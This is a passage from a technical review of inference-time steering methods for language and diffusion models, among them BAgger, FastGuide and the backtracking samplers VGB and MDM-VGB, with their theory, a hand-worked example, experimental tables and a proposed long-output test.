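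As a closer counterpart to noise injection, a developer could alter some prefixes at random, have the base model complete them, and train the scorer on the results. Whether this would help depends on how closely the random changes resemble the prefixes that steering produces. Training on artificial mistakes in chains of reasoning has given poor results, which is discouraging.

### Drift without a scorer

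An autoregressive video model makes a long video by using diffusion to generate a few frames, then generating the next few from those, and so on. Colours and detail often deteriorate as the video goes on. In *BAgger*, Po, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained such a model to correct this without using a scorer.

They adapted DAgger to a task for which no expert can supply the right answer. They had the model continue a real clip until its frames deteriorated, then reversed the result. The reversed clip starts with poor frames and ends with real ones, so it is an example of recovery. They changed the prompt to say that the video ran in reverse and excluded the poor opening frames from the training loss, so the model learned to continue from those frames but not to produce them. In each round, they added 27,000 reversed clips to the original 55,000 real ones and retrained the same starting model.

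Po and colleagues tested 50-second videos, ten times as long as the training clips. They measured drift by subtracting the average quality of all frames from the quality of the first fifth:

| Version | Drop in aesthetic score | Drop in image quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 5.12 | 7.34 |
| Original training, with noise added to earlier frames in use | 7.83 | 12.27 |
| Guidance towards consistency with earlier frames | 8.83 | 14.56 |
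| One round of BAgger | 4.84 | 11.83 |
| Two rounds | 3.79 | 5.92 |
| Three rounds | 3.29 | 3.57 |

Three rounds roughly halved the drop in image quality, but the first round made it worse because the model overcorrected and produced washed-out colours. Judging the method by that round alone would have been misleading. The later rounds also had more data, although each round used the same number of training steps.

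The original model drifted even though it was trained on frames with random noise, which suggests that random noise was a poor substitute for the model's own errors. Guidance towards consistency with earlier frames probably did harm because those frames had already deteriorated. Some of the drift may come from making videos much longer than the training clips.

This experiment matters for text because a base model can deteriorate without any scorer. If steered text gets worse towards the end, researchers need to compare it with unsteered text of the same length before they attribute the decline to the scorer. The training method does not transfer to text because reversed sentences are ungrammatical, while reversed video is usually still plausible.

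### Reusing guidance in diffusion language models

Some language models also use diffusion. A masked diffusion language model starts with a fixed number of blank positions and can fill them in any order, usually beginning where it is most confident. In the usual form, a position doesn't change once it is filled, so these models can't revise earlier choices as image diffusion models can.

To steer a text diffusion model, a program makes a rough completion of the text, scores it with a reward model and uses the gradient to adjust the token probabilities at every blank position. Repeating this after each new token is slow. *FastGuide* (Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) tested which parts of the calculation a program can reuse for several tokens.

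Reusing the guidance did little harm if the diffusion model recalculated its own probabilities after each token. Reusing those probabilities lowered quality even when the guidance was recalculated. When a program fills two positions from the same calculation, each token may be likely on its own while the pair makes no sense. Thaker and colleagues counted a conflict when placing the first token cut the second's probability to less than about 37 per cent of its earlier value. Guidance raised the average number of conflicts per prompt from 1.04 to 2.47, and the share of prompts with at least one from 58 to 90 per cent.

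FastGuide therefore computes the guidance once for up to eight positions but fills them one at a time, with an approximate update of the model's probabilities in between. It postpones any token whose probability is then below 0.5. The table shows the average reward of the best of four answers, each 128 tokens long, from a diffusion language model called Dream-7B:

| Test set | No guidance, one token at a time | Guidance, one token at a time | Guidance and probabilities both reused | FastGuide |
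|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 1.52 | 2.53 | 0.38 | 2.08 |
| RM-Bench | 4.41 | 5.42 | 2.32 | 4.70 |
| Reward-Bench-2 | 2.60 | 3.39 | 1.24 | 3.25 |

Reusing both parts gave worse results than using no guidance. FastGuide was about three to four times as fast as full guidance and kept 55, 29 and 82 per cent of the gain on the three sets. The loss on RM-Bench is considerable, and a separate judge model rated FastGuide's answers there no higher than unguided ones (4.04 against 4.06 out of 5). Some of the loss may come from the approximate update, so the table does not show how much comes from old guidance alone.

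One of their examples shows how a conflict can spread. The task was to find the length of a line segment, and a faster decoder called DAPD produced the right answer without guidance. With guidance, it produced 5² where the calculation needed 8², and the mistake carried through the remaining steps to a wrong answer.

Conflicts of this kind do not arise in ordinary autoregressive steering, because the base model recalculates its probabilities after every token. They could arise if a developer sped up generation by choosing several tokens at once. Reusing old guidance may not be safe in an autoregressive program either. Thaker and colleagues found that old guidance made the least difference where the model was already confident, and FastGuide fills those positions first. A left-to-right model has to choose the next token even when it is unsure.

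The form of the guidance matters too. FastGuide's old guidance still adjusts each possible token at each blank position separately, so it can favour one candidate over another. Rohatgi and colleagues' late scorer is only one token out of date, but it has no effect because it gives every candidate the same rating.

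## Can backtracking cancel the scorer's errors?

Ordinary text generation never revises a token, so a steered model has to build on every bad choice its scorer has caused. Most of the remedies discussed so far try to improve the scorer, but Rohatgi and colleagues changed the sampler. Their method, VGB (value-guided sampling with backtracking), uses the same imperfect ratings but can delete tokens as well as add them.

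### Between two extremes

The simplest way to avoid the scorer's errors is to drop the scorer and accept or reject whole outputs, which is exact but often impractically slow. The average number of attempts equals the largest ratio of an output's target probability to its base probability. For strings that must not contain a c, that ratio grows by a factor of 1.5 with every letter. Steering with exact ratings can reject one letter at a time, so 100 letters take only about 150 single-letter attempts. But if the ratings are wrong, no later check corrects them.

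Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* that, for some tasks, getting around this without a scorer takes a very large number of queries. In their example, a string of 0s and 1s passes if it has an even number of 1s. The base model chooses every digit but the last at random, then picks the last digit to make the number of 1s odd, unless the earlier digits match one secret string, in which case it makes the number even. For strings of D digits, any method that can only query the base model needs about 2^(D−1) queries to find the secret string.

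They also showed that a perfect yes-or-no scorer is not enough to sample from the target. Suppose the base model writes three random bits, and a string passes if it contains at least one 0. Seven strings pass, so each should come up one time in seven. A scorer that only checks whether a prefix can still succeed accepts everything until the prefix is 11, then forces a 0. As a result, 110 comes up a quarter of the time, and each of the other six strings comes up an eighth of the time.

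More search can't replace sampling either. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example where beam search fails even with an exact value function. The model generates strings of 20 random bits. Every string that starts with 1 has a reward of 1/512. A string that starts with 0 has a reward of 1 if its last ten bits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. The average reward after a first 0 is 1/1,024, so beam search discards every string that starts with 0 unless it keeps more than 512 paths. Sampling from the target distribution produces a string with a reward of 1 a third of the time.

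### A walk that can delete tokens

VGB treats all possible prefixes as a tree, with the empty prefix at the root and complete outputs at the tips. The program moves around this tree at random. From any prefix, it chooses between adding a token and deleting the last one, with these weights:

add a token: base(next | prefix) × V̂(prefix + next)

delete the last token: V̂(prefix)

V̂ is the scorer's rating, as before, except that complete outputs get their true final score. The weights for adding tokens are the same as in ordinary steering, so the option to delete is the only change to the rule. In the version Rohatgi and colleagues analyse, the program also leaves the prefix unchanged half the time. Without these pauses, the prefix would always have an even length after an even number of moves, so the probabilities would never settle.

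To see why this works, give each connection between a prefix and its one-token extension a weight:

weight = base(prefix + next) × V̂(prefix + next)

Here base(prefix + next) is the probability that the base model starts an output with prefix + next. At a given prefix, all the connections share the factor base(prefix). Dividing it out gives exactly the two weights above, so the program always picks a connection with probability proportional to its weight.

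In the long run, a walk of this kind spends time at each point in proportion to the total weight of the connections that meet there. At these proportions, the walk crosses each connection equally often in both directions, so the proportions stay the same. A complete output has only one connection, whose weight is the output's base probability times its true final score, so the walk visits complete outputs in exactly the target's proportions. Wrong ratings of unfinished text change how long the walk spends on prefixes, but not how it divides its time among complete outputs.

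Sinclair and Jerrum introduced this kind of walk in 1989 to turn approximate counting into accurate random sampling. Their version corresponds to the case where the base model makes every choice with equal probability and the final score is 0 or 1.

### A tree worked by hand

Suppose the base model writes two letters, each a or b with equal probability, and every string passes except bb. The target gives aa, ab and ba a third each. The true value of the prefix a is 1 and that of b is 0.5, but the scorer has them the wrong way round:

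| Prefix | True value | Rating | Weights of its connections | Long-run share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.75 | not needed | 0.25 + 0.50 | 25% |
| a | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 | 25% |
| b | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 + 0.25 | 25% |
| aa | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 8.3% |
| ab | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 8.3% |
| ba | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 8.3% |
| bb | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Ordinary steering would choose b first two-thirds of the time and then always finish with ba. VGB also moves from the empty prefix to b twice as often as to a, because b has the higher rating, but that rating also sets the weight for deleting b. VGB deletes from b with probability 2/3, compared with 1/3 from a. The two effects cancel, so the three passing strings get equal shares.

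The same mechanism corrects the late scorer from the earlier example, because its ratings distinguish 0 from 1 one step later. Away from the ends of the string, the program deletes a new 0 with probability 0.65 and a new 1 with probability 0.41, so 1s survive more often than 0s.

### The guarantee and its price

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if every rating of an unfinished prefix is within a factor κ of its true value, the walk comes close to the target after a number of moves proportional to κ⁴H², ignoring logarithms. The scorer's errors therefore lengthen the walk instead of making its result less accurate. Errors of up to 10 per cent multiply the bound by about 1.5, and errors of up to a factor of two multiply it by 16, whatever the length of the sequence. The ratings do not have to be consistent from one step to the next.

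The factor H² arises because the walk has no preferred direction. With accurate ratings, adding and deleting a token are equally likely, so the length of the prefix changes like the number of heads minus tails in a series of coin tosses. Reaching length H then takes H² moves on average. For 100 tokens that is 10,000 moves, compared with 100 for steering, and for 1,000 tokens it is a million, compared with 1,000.

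The walk also spends little of its time on complete outputs. With exact ratings, the connections at each level of the tree have the same total weight, so complete outputs get only 1/(2H) of the walk's time, or 1/200 for 100 tokens. The theorem guarantees that a run ends on a complete output with probability at least 1/(8κH). If it ends elsewhere, the program must restart, which brings the total computation to about H³. Making the walk pause longer at complete outputs reduces this to about H². Rohatgi and colleagues suspect that methods of this type cannot do much better.

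The program needs the exact final score to reach the target. If it has only a learned rating of complete outputs, the walk converges to the base distribution reweighted by that rating. The error still does not grow through the intermediate steps, but running VGB longer would not correct a flawed reward model. The program also cannot recover from a rating of zero on a prefix that could have succeeded, because the walk cannot cross a connection with zero weight to reach what lies beyond it. The theorem excludes this case by requiring every rating to be within a fixed factor of the truth.

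### Scorers that are accurate only on average

Few trained scorers have a guaranteed error bound on every prefix, so Rohatgi and colleagues proved a weaker result for scorers whose errors are limited on average. The result requires that, over prefixes drawn from the target distribution, the average of rating divided by true value and the average of true value divided by rating both be at most κ.

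The guarantee then concerns coverage. VGB's probability of writing an output is at most 48Hκ²/δ times smaller than the target's, except for outputs that together make up a share δ of the target's probability. For 100 tokens, ratings about 10 per cent off and δ = 0.1, this factor is about 58,000. A developer who can check outputs could still find a good one by drawing roughly that many samples and keeping the best. But the bound on the number of moves grows as H⁵/δ⁴, which exceeds 10¹⁴ for these numbers. The researchers did not try to find the smallest possible powers, so the result shows that exponential computation is avoidable but does not give a realistic estimate of how much is needed.

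Some natural-sounding assumptions are too weak for any efficient sampler, including the limits on average relative error over base text and on absolute error noted earlier. A small mean squared error in the logarithm of the ratings is also too weak, even if it holds over both base text and target text. In the counterexample, the base model rarely starts with a 0, while the target does so half the time and then nearly always follows a secret string. The scorer gives every continuation of the 0 the rating that is correct only for the secret string. Wrong continuations are rare in both kinds of text, so they hardly affect the average error, but the ratings don't help a sampler find the secret string. Averaging the ratio of the assigned rating to the correct one, rather than its logarithm, reveals the problem because an enormously overrated prefix raises the average even if it is rare.

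Backtracking therefore does not remove the need for a scorer that is accurate on prefixes from the target distribution.

If the scorer's absolute error never exceeds a small share ε of the base model's average final score on the prompt, adding ε times that average to every rating satisfies the average-case condition, with κ equal to 1 + 2ε. However, the developer has to know the average, and the limit on the error is strict when success is rare. For 100 letters without a c, the average is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the error can be no more than ε times that.

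### Tests of VGB

In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped each walk at the first complete output instead of running it for a fixed number of moves. This saves a lot of time, but the exact guarantee no longer applies. In the tree worked by hand, the first complete output is ba half the time, compared with two-thirds under steering and one-third in the target, so the shortcut reduces the error without removing it. With correct ratings, the shortcut would be exact on that tree.

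The first test used the strings of a, b and c, with trained scorers in place of the artificial one. VGB's output had a lower KL divergence from the target than steered output, and the gap grew as the strings got longer. This is direct evidence that backtracking reduces accumulated error, though only for strings of 5 to 10 letters. The number of moves grew roughly as H² for scorers with plenty of training data and considerably faster for scorers with little.

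The digit-block task shows the benefit most clearly. The scorer misses a mistake at the second-to-last digit but rates the completed block near zero, so VGB almost always deletes the mistake instead of completing the block. VGB found passing strings in less wall-clock time than steering with restarts, and its advantage grew with the number of blocks. The theorem does not strictly cover this case, because the scorer rates some prefixes above zero when their true value is zero.

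For the matching brackets, a small language model had to complete a 32-character string from an opening unlike its training data. This time the methods did not have the true final score. Each wrote 3,000 completions:

| Method | Correct (per cent) | Distinct correct strings | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8 | 43 | 17 |
| Steering | 58.0 | 132 | 17 |
| Highest-rated of 8 candidate tokens | 97.5 | 18 | 136 |
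| VGB | 93.2 | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4 | 120 | 78 |

Always keeping the highest-rated token was the most accurate method in the table but produced few different strings. VGB was nearly as accurate without losing variety. Adding momentum, which makes the walk more likely to keep going in the same direction, cut the number of steps by a factor of five.

VGB looks less attractive if the developer can check the brackets and wants any correct string, because restarting ordinary steering until it succeeds would take about 29 steps on average, far fewer than 393. The remaining reason to use VGB is to get the right mixture of strings. Rohatgi and colleagues tested this on 12 openings, now with the true final score available, by comparing where the opening brackets appeared. VGB's error was lower than steering's on all 12, averaging 0.25 against 0.39. VGB with momentum, the faster walk,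 was only about as good as steering.

Even here, rejecting whole outputs was competitive with VGB. It averaged about 604 steps across the 12 openings, compared with 416 for VGB, and it samples exactly from the target. The number of steps rejection needs grows exponentially with length, but this still has little effect when only 17 tokens are left to write.

The test on ordinary code used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 2024 model with half a billion parameters, to write a test case for a short Python function in 32 tokens. The researchers compared 1,000 correct outputs from each method with 1,000 from the target. The error in the distribution of list lengths was 69.8 for VGB and 92.2 for steering, with standard errors of 8.0 and 6.6. The two methods did about equally well on the types of object in the lists and on the share of distinct outputs. The result is encouraging but modest, because the gap between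 the two length errors is only a little over two standard errors and both figures include random variation between samples.

The scorer's inputs also mattered on this task. VGB produced more correct outputs than steering when the scorer used the average of the base model's internal states over the text so far, but not when it used only the state at the last token. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that the last state mostly reflects recent tokens. If the scorer can't detect an earlier mistake from that state, its scores can't lead VGB to go back and delete the mistake.

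A final test had no trained scorer. Qwen2.5-0.5B had to write a sentence without the letter e, which it managed in 6 of 10,000 unsteered attempts. Each prefix got a rating of zero if it contained an e and a positive rating otherwise. A constant controlled how often the program deleted tokens. GPT-4o mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those from ordinary steering across a range of constants. Its preference for VGB grew between 8 and 16 tokens but was roughly the same at 16 and 32. The probability a larger language model assigned to the sentences improved more steadily with length. This is the only one of these tests to vary length with a pretrained language model, and its longest outputs are about one sentence.

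### A simpler rule for going back

Botta and colleagues had tested a more direct form of backtracking. When the scorer rejects a prefix, the program deletes the last few tokens and rewrites them, choosing the most probable token at each step, up to a fixed number of times. The method is designed to produce valid outputs, not to sample them in the target's proportions.

Backtracking up to four times, deleting four tokens each time, cut errors from 462 to 200 in 10,000 completions of bracket strings that began in unusual ways. When the base model already excluded its least likely tokens, backtracking cut errors from 240 to 179. Some of the benefit of backtracking therefore overlaps with the benefit of more cautious sampling.

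They also used CodeLlama, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, to write sets of eight Python test cases in up to 384 tokens. The table gives the number of distinct correct cases as a share of those requested:

| Version | Distinct and correct (per cent) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| No backtracking | 66.0 | 4.2 |
| Backtracking with random ratings | 66.3 | 2.7 |
| Backtracking with a trained scorer | 71.4 | 1.1 |
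| Backtracking with perfect ratings | 71.9 | 2.2 |

Deleting at random did not help, so the improvement seems to depend on the ratings. The trained scorer did almost as well as a perfect one, so the base model is probably the limit. With the trained scorer, deleting ten tokens at a time instead of four lowered the result to 62.2 per cent. Botta and colleagues suggest that unnecessary rewriting gave the base model more chances to make mistakes. The outputs were longer than in the VGB tests, but backtracking was limited to four times per program, so the experiment tests occasional repair more than the control of error at every step.

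### Masking and adding noise

VGB can correct an early mistake only by deleting everything after it. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (Jeon, Vuong and Tao, 2026) removes this restriction for models that fill in blank positions in any order. Its method, MDM-VGB, can blank out any filled position and favours changes that lead to higher ratings.

A complete output now has several connections, one for each token the program could blank out. When the program changes one position at a time, these connections all have the same weight, set by the output's base probability and true final score, so complete outputs still appear in the right proportions. Copying VGB's weights to the larger network of partial outputs would make the walk exponentially slow. Jeon and colleagues add a factor that depends on the number of filled positions, which restores a bound proportional to H². They also prove that momentum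 reduces the time needed to reach the first complete output to order H, but only if the relative error in the ratings is no larger than about 1/H, or about 1 per cent for 100 tokens.

Free choice gave a large advantage in repairing faulty bracket strings. MDM-VGB repaired 99.4 per cent of them in an average of 30 moves, while VGB repaired 25.6 per cent in 128 moves.

In the tests of generation from scratch, the molecule and DNA columns give the share of outputs that scored as well as the base model's top 5 per cent. The protein column gives the share that held a required structure to within one ångström:

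| Method (per cent) | Sudoku solved | Molecules | DNA | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 92.9 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| Best of 16 outputs | 99.3 | 41.0 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
| Steering without going back | 86.9 | 39.1 | 5.8 | 15.0 |
| MDM-VGB | 92.0 | 61.3 | 41.1 | 62.0 |
| MDM-VGB with momentum | 100.0 | 90.6 | 70.5 | 82.0 |

Backtracking beat steering in every column, but steering made a single pass, while MDM-VGB was allowed as many steps as it takes to generate 16 outputs. Best-of-16 is a fairer comparison. MDM-VGB beat best-of-16 only on molecules without momentum, but on all four tasks with momentum. These results measure success, so they do not show whether the outputs matched the target's proportions.

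In October 2026, Jeon and Tao extended the idea to images and other continuous outputs. Their method, CS-VGB, chooses at each of a series of noise levels whether to remove noise or add it back. It weights the connection between two noisy images using the square root of the product of their ratings, and the connection to a clean image using only the exact final reward. Wrong ratings of noisy images therefore don't change the distribution of clean images.

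The result is exact only if the steps that remove noise precisely reverse the steps that add it. In a learned diffusion model they do so only approximately, and the mismatch can bias the result no matter how long the program runs. Text does not have this problem, since deleting a token exactly undoes adding it. In image generation and multi-robot planning, results kept improving with more computation, and image rewards rose above the level where methods that only remove noise had plateaued.

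### What a test on long outputs would need

Jeon and colleagues name GSM8K, MATH500, the programming benchmark HumanEval and SWE-bench as future goals. Current models solve nearly all of GSM8K's school arithmetic problems, which would leave little for backtracking to correct. A better test would use long outputs that the model often gets wrong and that a program can check exactly, such as code with a full set of tests or computer-checked proofs. A reward model could not replace the checker, because its own errors would remain in the result.

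Walking one token at a time is impractical for 10,000 tokens, because H² is 100 million moves. The program would have to add and delete whole blocks, such as a function or a step of a proof. If it generates several candidate blocks at each move, the compute required, measured in complete outputs, is roughly the number of blocks times the number of candidates. With 64 blocks and 8 candidates, one VGB output would take about as much compute as 512 ordinary ones. Larger blocks mean fewer moves, but good blocks are then rarer among the candidates.

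The comparison methods should get the same amount of computation. They should include the best of 512 ordinary outputs and ordinary steering with restarts, since both did well in the small tests. Researchers should also run some walks for their full length to measure how much error comes from stopping at the first complete output.

Measuring the distance from the target requires exact samples, which are normally hardest to get for long outputs. Researchers could build each output from short functions, with the base model writing each from its own prompt. They could then sample every function exactly by rejecting failures one function at a time, and join the results. The methods under test would have to write the whole program, using a scorer that rates unfinished programs. Outputs of 4, 16 and 64 functions would vary the length without making any single function harder.

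One set of runs should use realistic scorer errors and another artificial ones, such as ratings randomly raised or lowered by up to a factor of two. If the theory holds at this scale, the steered programs should move further from the exact samples as the number of functions grows, while the full walk should stay equally close but take longer. If the full walk also moves away, researchers would need to check whether it ran long enough and whether the scorer rated some good openings almost zero.
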